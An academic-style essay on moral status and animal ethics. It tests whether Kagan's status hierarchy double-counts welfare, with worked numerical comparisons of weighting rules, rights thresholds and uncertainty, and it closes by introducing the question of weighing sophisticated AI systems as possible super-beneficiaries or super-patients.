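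Another example separates respect from weight even among conscious beings. David Chalmers, whom Delon discusses, imagines conscious beings he calls Vulcans, after the characters in *Star Trek*. They have goals and projects but feel no pleasure, pain or other emotion. Chalmers suggests they would still have moral status, so it would be wrong to kill or imprison them.

But for a simple hedonist, a Vulcan has no welfare. Its welfare range is 0, and multiplying 0 by any status gives 0. If a Vulcan's agency protects it, the protection can't come from the status adjustment. The same would be true of an AI agent that had aims but no feelings, unless achieving those aims was good for it in the way Delon suggests.

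### Combinations that survive

Whether a status theory avoids double counting depends partly on the theory of welfare that goes with it. The table compares four views on this point.

| View of status | Simple hedonism | Desire theories | Objective-list theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wider welfare range raises status | Counts the range twice | Counts the range twice | Counts the range twice |
| Agency raises status because it makes better lives possible | Counts any effect on feelings twice | Counts complex aims twice | Counts autonomy and achievement twice |
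| Agency calls for respect, but equal pains count equally | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Agency calls for respect and makes each unit of welfare count for more | Little or no overlap, but the weight needs a reason | Large overlap, and the weight needs a reason besides welfare | Large overlap, and the weight needs a reason besides welfare |

The view in the third row is the easiest to defend. On this view, an agent's choices can limit what others may do to her without making her headaches matter more. Sebo may hold a similar view. Delon reports that Sebo argued in 2017 that agency affects how we ought to treat agents, though he rejects Kagan's hierarchy. A hierarchist could accept this view as an account of rights, but it doesn't provide a number by which to multiply welfare.

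Only the fourth row provides a multiplier that might escape the objection, and its difficulties depend on the theory of welfare. A hedonist can keep agency out of the welfare figure, but she believes that self-government benefits people only through their feelings, so it is especially puzzling that it should make the same pain matter more. An objective-list theorist can easily explain why agency is valuable by saying that it is good to run one's own life, but she has already counted that good in the welfare figure.

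McMahan's argument from killing to suffering is the best attempt so far to fill the gap. He leans towards the view that an animal's suffering matters less than equal suffering in a person, but finds it hard to believe that it could matter much less. A hierarchist could perhaps appeal to him to justify multiplying a pig's pain by 0.9, but not by 0.2.

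## Using status to set rights instead of multiplying welfare

A hierarchist could stop adjusting welfare for status but keep the idea that agency calls for respect. On this view, welfare determines how much a being stands to lose, and status determines what others may do to it. A person's ability to plan would still affect both the size of her loss and the strength of her rights. But rights don't measure loss, so the hierarchist may hope to avoid double-counting.

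The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* draws a similar contrast. For utilitarians, a being has status if its interests must enter the calculation of which action does the most good. For others, status gives us reasons to act for the being's sake that come before this calculation and may conflict with it. Delon mentions a view of the second kind, on which a being's status is the treatment that moral agents owe it. He thinks one can hold that status in this sense varies in degree without accepting what he calls Kagan's "double-counting hierarchy".

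### Outcomes and rights

Lloyd distinguishes hierarchy about outcomes, which is the view behind the status adjustment, from hierarchy about rights, which concerns what we may do to produce good outcomes. A right against harm forbids harming a being even when doing so would do more good than harm overall, unless the good is large enough to override the right. Hierarchists about rights hold that animals' rights are at least easier to override than people's.

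Someone can accept either kind of hierarchy without the other. Kagan accepts both, as Elmore (2022) explains in *Review of How to Count Animals, more or less*. Kagan thinks a being with less autonomy has weaker rights.

The organ cases mentioned earlier illustrate the difference. Many people would forbid a surgeon to take one person's organs to save five others, but would let her do the same with rabbits. Even Lloyd, a unitarian, concedes that intuitions probably support hierarchy about rights more firmly than hierarchy about outcomes.

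These cases avoid a difficulty that spoiled the toothaches. Suppose that a person would lose 100 units of welfare by dying and a rabbit 5. The surgeon would save 500 units at a cost of 100 in the human case, and 25 units at a cost of 5 in the rabbit case. Either way, she saves five times as much as she destroys. Multiplying every rabbit's welfare by a status of 0.2 would not change this, because the 0.2 applies to the rabbits she saves as well as the one she kills. So neither a narrower welfare range nor a status adjustment can explain why people judge the cases differently. A right that is stronger in humans can. (A utilitarian can offer another explanation, which is that people would stop going to hospital if surgeons behaved like this, while rabbits would never find out.)

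It is also easier to see why a sophisticated mind should affect rights than why it should make an equal pain worse. Philosophers who believe in natural rights often think they exist to protect people's autonomy, meaning their ability to reason about how to live and make their own plans. If a surgeon kills a woman for her organs, she loses the years she had planned, which is a loss of welfare. The surgeon also takes over a decision about her body and life that was hers to make. Her ability to plan is relevant to both the loss of welfare and the violation of her rights, for different reasons.

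### A treatment for each capacity

James Rachels, whom Rethink Priorities quotes, takes the separation further. He thinks it is a mistake to look for a few characteristics that entitle some creatures to respectful treatment in general, because each characteristic bears on some kinds of treatment but not others. The ability to feel pain is a reason not to torture a being, self-consciousness is a reason not to humiliate it, and autonomy is a reason not to coerce it. He concludes that a being has moral standing only with respect to particular ways of treating it.

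Autonomy would therefore not make a stubbed toe matter more. But it would matter in two ways if someone locked a person up. She would lose whatever she had planned to do outside, and her jailer would override her will. She could still object to being overruled even if she lost very little because her plans for the week were dull and the cell was comfortable.

Rachels's examples differ in this respect. Torture is bad for a being because it hurts, so the ability to feel pain may matter only through the welfare at stake. A unitarian who counts the pain has already accounted for that reason. If sentience also grounds a right, so that we may not torture one dog to spare two others the same pain, we need a further reason to explain the right. Humiliation falls in between, since it usually hurts its victim but may also wrong someone who never learns of it.

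Kagan allows that different capacities might be the basis for different moral claims, so that a being could have high status for some purposes and low status for others. He thinks using a single scale is justified for now because we understand so little about status. This simplification may be harmless for a rough ranking of animals, but it is riskier when we are checking for double counting. On a single scale, a person's autonomy can raise the weight of her toothache, even though the reason for respecting autonomy may not apply to toothaches.

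A single scale of moral status can also mislead us about how to treat beings with different capacities. In an example from Rethink Priorities, it is usually wrong to restrict an adult's movements, but we should usually restrict a baby's. We owe the baby supervision rather than a weaker form of the adult's freedom of movement.

### Equal interests and unequal rights

DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Moral Status*, combine equal weights for welfare with unequal rights. They hold that comparable interests count equally in all sentient beings, and that we may impose a loss on one being to spare another a greater loss unless a right forbids it. They attribute such rights to persons, meaning beings with a "narrative identity", who understand themselves as lasting over time and as having something like a life story. Typical human beings past the toddler years qualify. A being with some awareness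 of itself over time, but no life story, has rights that are easier to override. A sentient being with no awareness of itself over time has no rights, though its pain still counts in full.

The same capacity also affects how much a person has at stake. DeGrazia and Millum compare a healthy adult and a healthy cat, each confined to a house. Both would like to go out, but the adult probably has plans and relationships that confinement would ruin, so she loses more. She also loses more by dying. DeGrazia and Millum do not treat these larger losses as a reason to give her interests extra weight.

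DeGrazia and Millum explain why persons have rights by imagining Abe, a former college rower who has just become a father and wants above all to raise his children. His country conscripts him to train for the Olympics, far from home, for the good of the nation and the sport. Conscription defeats the long-term aims that Abe's life story gives him, and DeGrazia and Millum say that persons have a substantial interest in having rights that protect such aims.

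If that were the whole explanation, it would be open to the double-counting objection. An accurate estimate of Abe's welfare already includes the family life he would lose, and it can include the anxiety of living in a country that might conscript anyone. If the public's pleasure in a gold medal still outweighs all this, pointing to Abe's family life again can't show that conscription is wrong.

DeGrazia and Millum have a better reason, drawn from what John Rawls called "the separateness of persons". They imagine creatures that live from moment to moment, with no memories or expectations. It matters little to such creatures which of them has a future pleasure, so a gain to one can make up for a loss to another. Abe, by contrast, has his own life to lead, and other people's enjoyment of the rowing does not make up for his missing his children's early years. This reason concerns whether gains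 to some can justify losses to others. It would apply even if Abe's loss were smaller, so it doesn't count the size of his loss a second time.

The argument is less convincing when used to show that momentary creatures are replaceable. A creature that can't compare its own pain with another's still feels only its own, and nothing compensates it when the benefit goes to another. This is a reason to extend rights to more animals, but it doesn't affect the claim that Abe's life story can count in two places.

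### McMahan's thresholds

McMahan proposed a different way to separate rights from welfare in *The Ethics of Killing*, then tested and revised it in *Challenges to Human Equality* (2008). He starts from the common belief that wrongful killings are all equally wrong when the victims are persons, but not when they are animals. His original account therefore has two tiers, divided by a threshold of psychological capacity. Below it, how wrong it is to kill a being depends on the strength of its interest in continuing to live. Above it, killing is wrong because it violates the respect that all persons are equally due.

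This account never multiplies the size of a victim's loss by the respect she is due. Killing a dog is worse than killing a lizard because the dog's richer mind gives it more to lose. A person's mind puts her above the threshold, where the size of her loss no longer affects how wrong it is to kill her. The capacities that separate a person from a dog therefore make her loss larger but can't also give that loss extra weight.

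But that separation creates difficulties, and McMahan lists seven challenges to his own account. One is that it is worse to break someone's leg than her toe, so it seems arbitrary that killing should be no worse when it takes seventy years from the victim than when it takes one. In another, someone can save hundreds of passengers on a runaway train by diverting it onto one of two tracks. A 20-year-old is stuck on one track and a 90-year-old on the other. Many people would choose the track with the 90-year-old because he has less to lose. If the size of the loss matters there, it seems it should also matter in a murder. A third challenge is that children's minds develop gradually, so it is hard to believe that each of us suddenly became everyone else's moral equal.

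To meet the third challenge, McMahan adds a middle tier. Beings just above a lower threshold have very weak protection: someone may sacrifice one of them to prevent harm to others, provided that the harm prevented is slightly greater than a consequentialist would require. Protection grows with psychological capacity up to a higher threshold. Everyone above that has what he calls "maximum inviolability", and others may sacrifice an innocent person only to avert some vastly greater harm to innocent people who are also above it. (He allows that aliens with much greater capacities than ours might be harder still to sacrifice.)

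The middle tier makes the change in status as a child grows up less abrupt, but it brings back the overlap between welfare and status. A chimpanzee's capacities may give it more to lose than a less sophisticated animal in the same tier, and they also increase how far the benefit of killing the chimpanzee must exceed that loss. A defender of the middle tier therefore needs a reason for the stronger protection other than the larger loss. The two-tier account needed no such reason for animals.

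McMahan also considers removing the thresholds, so that protection keeps rising with capacity. He thinks such a view would most plausibly deal with harms short of death by weighting each individual's interests by their psychological capacity. This is the status adjustment, now applied among ordinary adults too, and he finds it elitist and deeply counterintuitive. A hierarchist about rights can reject this weighting, since a rule about when we may hurt someone doesn't determine whose headache to treat first. But McMahan's discussion shows how easily a hierarchy of rights leads to weighting interests if a theory describes a right only by the weight it gives to a harm.

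### Putting a number on a right

Lloyd describes such a theory, citing Kagan's book. Inflicting a harm h on a being is permissible only if

benefit ≥ m × h

where m is proportional to the victim's status. Lloyd states the rule for pain and pleasure, but it can cover other gains and losses. If m is 10 for a person, nobody may cause her 3 units of pain without producing at least 30 units of benefit.

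Take the hypothetical animal with a fifth of a person's mental sophistication. Suppose the person would lose 100 units of welfare by dying and the animal 20, because a more sophisticated life contains more welfare, and that m is 10 for the person and 2 for the animal, because greater sophistication gives a higher status.

| | Person | Animal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare lost by dying | 100 | 20 | 5 |
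| Benefit needed to justify killing | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 2 × 20 = 40 | 25 |
| That benefit in lives of the victim's own kind | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Benefit needed to justify inflicting 10 units of pain | 10 × 10 = 100 | 2 × 10 = 20 | 5 |

If m and h both grow with sophistication, the benefit needed to justify killing grows with the square of sophistication, just as status-adjusted welfare did. So a hierarchist doesn't remove the overlap just by moving status from outcomes to rights. She may even add to it if she follows Kagan in accepting both kinds of hierarchy and adjusts the animal's loss for status before applying m. The loss would then shrink from 20 units to 4, and the benefit needed to justify killing the animal would shrink to 8. Killing the person would require 125 times as much benefit as killing the animal.

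The square appears only when the victim and the beneficiaries are of different kinds, as when a laboratory kills animals to develop a treatment for people. In the organ cases, they are of the same kind. Saving five people yields 500 units, less than the 1,000 required, while saving five of the animals yields 100, more than the 40 required. The animals' lower welfare cancels out because it reduces the victim's loss and the benefit to those saved in the same proportion, so sophistication affects the comparison only through m. Lloyd gives a similar example, in which the number of dogs one must save to justify taking an unconsenting dog's organs is half the number of people one must save to justify taking a person's.

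The hierarchist can defend the square by replying that h measures what the victim loses, m protects the victim against being used, and a capacity may properly affect both. She can defend m even where the stakes are equal, as in the last row of the table. A person can decide whether to bear 10 units of pain for others, and someone who hurts her without asking takes that decision away. The animal can't make that decision, so hurting the person takes more justification. This explanation doesn't depend on anything else the person might lose, so m doesn't repeat the reason for h.

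I find nothing wrong with that reply as far as it goes, but it doesn't justify everything in the formula.

 

If m protects against being used, it applies to only some harms. Someone who diverts a runaway train harms the man on the side track but doesn't use him, because the diversion would work just as well if that track were empty. A charity choosing which patient to treat doesn't use anyone either. So m would not apply to either decision.

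Multiplying by h also ties the protection to the size of the harm. Suppose a doctor tests a harmless drug on a sleeping patient without her consent. Then h is 0, so m × h is 0 and any benefit would justify the test. Yet he has used her, and her autonomy counts against that as much as it would if the drug hurt. The hierarchist could add a fixed amount to the benefit required, however small the harm. But the multiplier would then cover only the part of the right that grows with the harm, and the hierarchist would still have to explain why that part grows in proportion to the harm.

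Strict proportionality also causes a problem at the bottom of the scale. If m is 10 for a person and a mouse has a twentieth of her status, m is 0.5 for the mouse. The formula then allows someone to cause the mouse 10 units of pain for a benefit of only 5. No right could have that effect, since even without rights the benefit would have to be at least as large as the harm. An m below 1 discounts the mouse's pain, which is a form of hierarchy about outcomes. The hierarchist can avoid this by starting m at 1 and letting status raise it, much as protection starts in McMahan's middle tier. With m = 1 + 9 × status, the person's m is still 10 and the animal's is 2.8. Killing the person then requires about 18 times as much benefit as killing the animal, so the overlap is smaller but remains.

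### Whether animals need weaker rights

Kagan argues for graded rights with the case of a castaway who must kill a deer or a fish to survive. As Elmore reports the argument, a unitarian who believes in rights would have to forbid the killing. If the right to life is absolute, nothing can override it. Even if a large enough benefit can override it, saving one castaway isn't enough, because for the unitarian the fish's right is as strong as a person's.

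The formula shows that the second claim depends on how we measure the benefit. Suppose m is 10 for every being, and the castaway would lose 100 units by dying and a fish 2. Killing the fish requires a benefit of 20, so the castaway may eat it. Its right is as strong as his, but it has much less to lose. He may not kill an animal that would lose 20 units, since that requires a benefit of 200, and he may not live on fish for long, since killing six requires 120. Kagan's case is therefore some evidence that animals have weaker rights, but less than it seems, because the small size of the fish's loss explains part of our verdict. Kagan's argument would be stronger if the rule counted lives instead of welfare.

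Another way to save the castaway is to give rights to persons only. Kagan replies that animals have at least some of whatever capacity grounds rights, so they have rights too, only weaker ones. This is a good reply to anyone who says that animals have no autonomy at all, since a dog chooses between paths and a chimpanzee may prepare for the next day. It works less well against DeGrazia and Millum, who already give weaker rights to animals with some awareness of themselves over time and deny rights only to creatures that may lack this awareness, perhaps including crabs.

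Rights also need not vary in strength just because autonomy does. Once a hospital finds a patient competent to refuse an operation, her right to refuse doesn't depend on how intelligent she is. If rights work like this, a difference in planning ability between two competent adults may affect how much each would lose, but not how strongly her rights protect her. It could affect both only between beings on different sides of a threshold. If rights instead vary with capacity at every level, as Kagan's argument suggests, the overlap could arise between any two beings whose capacities differ, unless he groups them into the same level.

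With a threshold, a tiny difference in capacity can make a large difference in protection. Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, argues that any line McMahan draws between equals and unequals will be arbitrary, and that adding an intermediate status doesn't solve the problem. McMahan recognizes the difficulty. It seems wrong never to allow sacrificing a person barely above his higher threshold for any number of beings barely below it, but if the threshold doesn't protect that person, its purpose is hard to explain.

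Both graded rights and thresholds also have trouble with people who have severe cognitive impairments. If the strength of a right depends on actual autonomy, a surgeon would need little more justification to take such a person's organs than to take a dog's, which Lloyd expects most people to reject. Kagan avoids this by counting capacities that the person could have had. But planning was supposed to strengthen rights because rights protect people's control over their own lives, and someone who has never been able to plan has no such control to protect. Kagan therefore needs a different reason for that person's rights, and Lloyd doubts that capacities the person merely could have had are important enough to provide one.

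## Choosing a weighting rule, with worked numbers

Someone who has made both checks knows which capacities her welfare figures already include and how strong her reason is for also weighting welfare by status. She then needs a rule to turn those findings into numbers.

I compare the options using the animal and the person from the earlier example, with capacities of 0.2 and 1, and what Kagan calls a superior being, with a capacity of 10. Each being's welfare range equals its capacity, and each loses its whole range. These figures and the statuses in the table are illustrative.

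| Rule | Status of animal, person and superior being | Animal's loss | Person's loss | Superior being's loss | Twelve animals' losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No status adjustment | 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Status proportional to capacity | 0.2, 1, 10 | 0.04 | 1 | 100 | 0.48 |
| Status capped at that of persons | 0.2, 1, 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 10 | 0.48 |
| A few broad levels | 0.25, 1, 2 | 0.05 | 1 | 20 | 0.6 |
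| A separate agency score | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1.2 |

The choice of rule can change what a charity should do. A charity that can save either one person or twelve animals from such a loss should save the animals if it makes no status adjustment or uses the agency score. Under the other three rules, it should save the person.

### No adjustment and proportional adjustment

Making no adjustment has the advantage that each capacity counts only as far as it affects welfare, so nobody has to explain why a pain should matter more in one being than an equal pain in another. But even without an adjustment for status, the superior being's loss counts as much as the losses of ten people, because it has ten times as much to lose.

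The rule gives the wrong result if the welfare figure already includes a hidden status weight, as survey answers may. One way to check is to ask whether the people who supplied the figure would change it if they became unitarians. If the figure measures only welfare, it should stay the same.

Making status proportional to capacity is the most literal way to apply Kagan's presumption that beings with more of the relevant features count for more. It also avoids drawing lines between kinds of beings. Kagan's definition, which Rethink Priorities quotes, implies that a unit of welfare has more value in a being of higher status, but it doesn't specify how much more.

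Under this rule the superior being's loss is 2,500 times as bad as the animal's, although the superior being has only 50 times as much to lose. The squaring also affects small revisions. Suppose a new study of the animal's memory leads an evaluator to lower her estimate of its capacity by 10%. She lowers both its range and its status by 10%, so the value of its loss falls by 19%. If she can explain only one of those reductions, she is counting the animal's poor memory twice.

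The same thing happens among people. If one adult had 10% more capacity than another, her loss would count for 21% more. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan says he is mostly content to treat such differences as real but too small to matter in practice, since they are trivial compared with the difference between a person and a fly. But even a small difference could decide which of two patients gets a hospital bed. Kagan expects many readers to want a firmer guarantee of equality, and either a cap or a system of broad levels would provide one.

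### A cap at the status of persons

With a cap, status rises with capacity only up to the status of a person. The superior being's loss falls from 100 to 10, which ends the double weighting for beings above persons, but the animal's loss stays at 0.04 because beings below persons are still double weighted.

The best-known case for a ceiling comes from the debate on whether biotechnology or computer implants could raise people's moral status. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, sets out the doubts of the philosopher Allen Buchanan. Buchanan defines a person as a being that can reason about what to do, hold others accountable and be held accountable. He treats this capacity as a threshold, which explains why people who reason badly have the same status as people who reason well. In Agar's example, implants that gave a sheep a human mind would raise its status. The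 same technology could make a person much cleverer, but on Buchanan's view they would still be a person, with the same status as before.

Agar replies by distinguishing strong thresholds from weak ones, following Thomas Douglas. Beyond a strong threshold, no improvement in the relevant capacities affects status. Beyond a weak threshold, moderate improvements make no difference, but very large ones might. Language schools use weak thresholds when they sort students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Two students in the intermediate class may differ a good deal in ability, and there can still be an advanced class above them.

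Both kinds of threshold can give all existing people the same status, so human equality is no evidence for one over the other. They differ only in the status they give the superior being. A strong threshold gives it a status of 1, so its loss counts for 10, while a weak threshold might give it a status of 2, so its loss would count for 20.

Buchanan also takes persons to be inviolable, which seems to leave no room for stronger protection. Agar answers with McMahan's view that inviolability comes in degrees. Agar thinks it would be acceptable to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant to stop the reactor from destroying a town. If saving enough lives can justify killing a person, a superior being might still be protected when that many lives were at stake.

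Buchanan's most serious challenge is that nobody can say what a higher threshold would be like. We can imagine a being that does enormous sums in its head, but it is hard to see why this would give it a higher status. Agar expects this failure. If a higher status depended on a cognitive capacity, beings without that capacity typically couldn't understand it properly, just as someone who can't follow the proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem doesn't really understand it. He would defer on this question to sincere beings with greater minds, as a moderately talented mathematics student defers to a better one.

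Agar is right that our inability to describe a higher status is weak evidence against it, but he admits that we would also expect this inability if there were no such status. Deferring to greater minds is riskier in ethics than in mathematics, because these beings would be judging their own importance. Their sincerity would not make that judgment reliable, since the emperor in Ouyang's example was presumably sincere too. Even if a higher status is possible, an evaluator who can't describe a being's relevant capacity has no basis for setting its status at 2 rather than 1.1 or 50.

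Even if Buchanan is right, his argument doesn't support the capped rule in the table. He explains why status stays constant above the threshold, but not why it should rise in proportion to capacity below it. His view fits better with two levels, one for persons and a lower one for every other sentient being. If the lower level were 0.5, the animal's loss would count for 0.1, and a dog and a mouse would differ only in how much welfare each had at stake.

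The capped rule instead lets status rise with capacity until it reaches Buchanan's ceiling. Kagan considers a similar view, on which status rises through the animal kingdom and levels off over the range of normal human capacities. He objects that it is hard to see what is special about that range. A cap also creates an asymmetry, since losing some of a capacity can matter enormously, while gaining more of it doesn't matter at all. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* makes the related point that defenders of any threshold must justify the degree of a property that status requires, as well as the choice of property.

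The double-counting objection can't supply that justification. If capacity provides a second reason for weighting below the line, someone has to explain why that reason stops applying exactly at the line. If it doesn't, the weighting should be dropped below the line as well. A person misuses the cap if she objects to double counting when the superior being's loss comes to 100 but not when the animal's comes to 0.04.

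She can test herself by imagining that superior beings set the cap at their own level. Their status is then 1, a person's is 0.1 and the animal's is 0.02. The three losses become 10, 0.1 and 0.004, so the superior being's loss is again 100 times as bad as the person's. If she would call that unfair, she should worry about how the present cap treats the animal.

### A few broad levels

Kagan's solution is to have a few broad levels of status. Everyone within a given range of capacity then has the same status, and because there are several such ranges, human beings are not a special case. He calls the reasoning behind this practical realism, because it fits moral rules to the limits of real people. He compares his approach to the rule against harming innocent people, which is worth keeping even though harming someone would occasionally do more good, because we are poor at recognising the exceptions.

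On this view we would normally assign status by species, or by some broader group. Kagan adds that most people underestimate animals' minds, so they would probably place animals much too low if they judged each one separately. He allows exceptions when an individual's capacities are unmistakable. If a vitamin turned a golden retriever into a person who discussed its plans for next summer, the dog should have a person's status. He would also add a few levels if we met superior beings, which makes his view closer to a series of weak thresholds than to a cap.

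Kagan's tentative scheme has six levels. Persons come first, followed by dolphins, whales, squid and great apes. The two levels described earlier come next, with pigs third and rabbits fourth. Fish, reptiles and most birds are fifth, and insects and spiders are last. A charity that wants to multiply welfare by moral status needs to know how far apart the levels are as well as their order. Rethink Priorities asks whether the top level is slightly more valuable than the next, twice as valuable or ten times as valuable.

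The answer makes a large difference for chickens, for example. They are on the fifth of Kagan's six levels, and their median estimated welfare range, given earlier, is 0.332 of a human's. The spacings below are illustrative.

| Spacing of the six levels | Chicken's status | Value of losing its whole range | Chickens whose losses equal one person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps from 1/6 to 1 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 9 |
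| Each level half the one above | 0.0625 | 0.021 | 48 |
| Each level a tenth of the one above | 0.0001 | 0.00003 | About 30,000 |

Rethink Priorities warns that the number of levels matters too. If each level is worth half the one above, splitting dogs and pigs into separate levels would halve the status of every chicken, even without new evidence about chickens.

Levels also create sudden jumps. Suppose one animal has a range of 0.21, which puts it just inside a level worth 0.25, and another has a range of 0.19, which puts it in the level below, worth 0.125. Their losses count for about 0.053 and 0.024, so a difference of about 10% in capacity makes one loss count more than twice as much as the other.

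Kagan can reply that any rule simple enough to use will have some results like this. That reply is convincing for everyday decisions, such as whether to set a mousetrap, but less so for a charity with a research budget, which can study the few species it might help. Fewer levels also make each mistake larger. Putting an animal one level too low reduces its status by about 0.17 with six equal steps, but by 0.01 with a hundred.

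Practical realism takes account of our limited motivation as well as our limited knowledge. Kagan suggests that if people couldn't bring themselves to treat severely impaired humans like animals with similar minds, the best rules might give those humans a higher status. Similar reasoning could support a cap. If people would never give way to a superior being, the best rules for people might give it the same status as them. But then its status would depend on our stubbornness, and it could fairly object to receiving less help for that reason.

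An evaluator can most easily abuse the levels by adjusting the gaps between them until the totals look right. She should set the gaps before calculating the totals, by comparing equally intense pains at different levels. If each level is worth a tenth of the one above, a person's pain matters 10,000 times as much as an equally intense pain in a chicken. Few hierarchists would say that if asked directly, and those who wouldn't should not use gaps that imply it.

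### A separate agency score

In the table, the animal has an agency score of 0.5, perhaps because it makes choices but can't plan far ahead. The person and the superior being both score 1 because each can fully govern its own life. The animal's loss then counts for 0.1, half its unadjusted value.

This rule has a better answer to the double-counting objection than any other rule in the table that gives the animal a lower status, because its score measures something that may call for respect in its own right, whereas the range measures what a being can lose. The rule also has a natural stopping point, since a being that can already run its own life may not gain a stronger claim to do so by becoming cleverer. But respect for agency gives at best a weak reason to make pain count for more. McMahan's argument might support a status of 0.9 for the animal, in which case its loss would count for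 0.18, close to the 0.2 it gets without any adjustment.

An evaluator can check whether her score measures agency by asking how new evidence would change it. Suppose researchers discovered that the animal feels everything twice as intensely as they had thought, but learned nothing new about its choices. Its welfare range should rise from 0.2 to 0.4 and its agency score should stay at 0.5, so that its loss counts for 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If she is inclined to raise the score as well, she is using it as a second measure of welfare. She should also be suspicious if her agency scores for twenty species nearly match their welfare ranges. Agency and welfare might rise together that closely, but she may have used the same evidence for both.

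### Status used only for distribution

A hierarchist could also stop weighting welfare by status and use status only to decide who is badly off. This would keep what Kagan wanted from the argument from distribution, which was to avoid giving contented mice priority over struggling people. Denying that animals have any claim to a fair share would also avoid that result, but according to Crummett, Kagan rejects this because if distribution matters for people's welfare, it is hard to see why it wouldn't matter for animals.

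The priority view is a convenient place to start. In the version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, we rank outcomes by adding up everyone's well-being after applying a function f to it. The function always rises, so more welfare is always better. It is also concave, which means that each further unit adds less than the one before, so a unit does more good for someone who has little. One way to add status, constructed here for illustration, is

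value = s × f(w/s)

Here s is the being's status and w is its welfare level, so w/s is the adjusted level used earlier to compare the mouse and the human. The s in front looks like the usual status weight, but its effect is different, as we can see by giving the being a little more welfare. The rate at which value rises is

s × f′(w/s) × (1/s) = f′(w/s)

where f′ is the slope of f. The s in front cancels against the 1/s that comes from the division. A further unit of welfare is therefore worth f′(w/s), and status affects it only by changing how well off the being counts as being.

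Suppose f is the square root. A person with a welfare level of 10 and a status of 1 has a w/s of 10, and so does a mouse with a welfare level of 1 and a status of 0.1. A small pain of equal size is then equally bad for both, whereas any multiplier below 1 for the mouse would make its pain count for less. But if the mouse's welfare level is 9, as in the earlier example, its w/s is 90. A further unit of welfare is then worth only a third as much to the mouse as to the person, so the person has priority, as Kagan wanted.

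If f is linear, status cancels out. With f(x) = x, the value is s × (w/s) = w, and every unit of welfare counts the same. Status therefore makes no difference in this formula for a utilitarian, who gives no priority to the worse off.

The formula also avoids squaring capacity. Suppose the animal, the person and the superior being have statuses equal to their capacities of 0.2, 1 and 10. If each falls from a welfare level equal to its capacity to 0, its w/s falls from 1 to 0. With the square root, the weighted losses are 0.2, 1 and 10, the same as the losses in welfare itself. If all three had a status of 1, the weighted losses would be about 0.45, 1 and 3.16, because the priority view discounts gains and losses at high levels of welfare. Adjusting for status removes that discount for beings whose high welfare is normal for their kind.

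The formula doesn't solve the earlier problems with negative welfare and with Crummett's elves. (The square root doesn't even work below zero, though other concave functions do.)

Kagan also weights well-being itself by status. If we add that weight to the formula, it becomes s × s × f(w/s), and the three losses become 0.04, 1 and 100. An evaluator who means to use status only for distribution can check for an extra multiplier by making f linear. If status still affects her answer, she has left one in the calculation.

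### When the figures are uncertain

Nobody knows any of these capacities exactly, and the published estimates are very wide. Without a status adjustment, an evaluator who wants the expected loss can simply use the average of the possible ranges. If she multiplies by an uncertain status, she can't just multiply the two averages, because

expected (status × welfare) = expected status × expected welfare + covariance

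The covariance measures how far status and welfare rise and fall together. It is positive if status tends to be high in the possibilities where a lot of welfare is at stake.

Suppose a being's capacity is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9, so its expected capacity is 1, the same as a person's. If its range and status both equal its capacity, losing its whole range counts for either 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 or 1.9 × 1.9 = 3.61. The average is 1.81, so on the proportional rule this being's loss is worth 1.81 times a person's. An evaluator who multiplies the average status by the average range gets only 1, because that calculation leaves out the covariance of 0.81.

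Under the other rules, the same uncertainty gives an expected loss of 1 without a status adjustment and 0.955 with a cap, the average of 0.01 and 1.9. The expected loss is also 1 with an agency score that averages 1 and is unrelated to the range. The covariance between range and status can also be negative. The being might either feel intensely and have little agency, with a range of 1.9 and a status of 0.1, or feel little and have a great deal of agency, with a range of 0.1 and a status of 1.9. The product is 0.19 in both cases, far below 1, the product of the averages.

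A hierarchist who has a good reason to make status proportional to capacity must include the extra 0.81. If she has no such reason, she should drop the status weight, which also removes the covariance. If she keeps the weight, she can't treat range and status as unrelated. It is easy to make this mistake in a simulation by drawing the two separately in each run. She should instead draw the capacity once per run and calculate both from it.

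The two figures can also covary when the moral reasons for them are separate. An evaluator may believe that status depends on agency and welfare range on feeling, but use the same memory test as evidence for both. If the test is misleading, both figures will be wrong in the same direction.

Squaring also gives unlikely high capacities more influence. Suppose a being has a 90% chance of a capacity of 0.5 and a 10% chance of a capacity of 10. Without a status adjustment, its expected loss is 0.45 + 1 = 1.45, and the unlikely possibility accounts for about 69% of it. With proportional status, the expected loss is 0.225 + 10 = 10.225, and the unlikely possibility accounts for about 98%, so the decision depends almost entirely on a case the evaluator thinks is probably false.

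She may be unsure about the rule as well as the capacities. Suppose she thinks that making no adjustment and making status proportional are equally likely to be right. If she averages their results, her choice depends on whether she measures in people or animals, and neither rule determines which unit to use. If a person's loss is set at 1, the animal's loss is 0.2 without an adjustment and 0.04 with proportional status, for an average of 0.12. Saving twelve animals is then worth 1.44, so she should choose them over the person. If the animal's loss is set at 1 instead, the person's loss is 5 without an adjustment and 25 with proportional status, for an average of 15, so she should choose the person over twelve animals.

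It is safer to work out the decision under each rule before trying to combine them. Every rule compared here favours the person if saving them means leaving fewer than five of these animals to their loss, and favours the animals if it means leaving more than 25. She has to choose between the rules only when the number is between 5 and 25.

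## Weighing highly sophisticated AI systems

The superior being in the last section had ten times a person's capacity in every respect, but an AI system's abilities might be much more uneven. It might reason better than any person but feel almost nothing, or it might be unable to make simple plans yet feel more intensely than any person. Nobody knows whether any existing AI system has welfare, so any weight given to such a system is conditional on its having welfare.

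### Super-beneficiaries and super-patients

The philosopher Robert Nozick challenged utilitarianism with "utility monsters", imaginary beings that gain so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require those sacrifices. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that advanced technology could create similar beings. They consider Nozick's term pejorative and replace it with two others. A super-beneficiary is a being "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". A super-patient is a being with superhuman moral status, whose interests count for more than equally strong human interests. They give Kagan's status weight as an example of how this could work.

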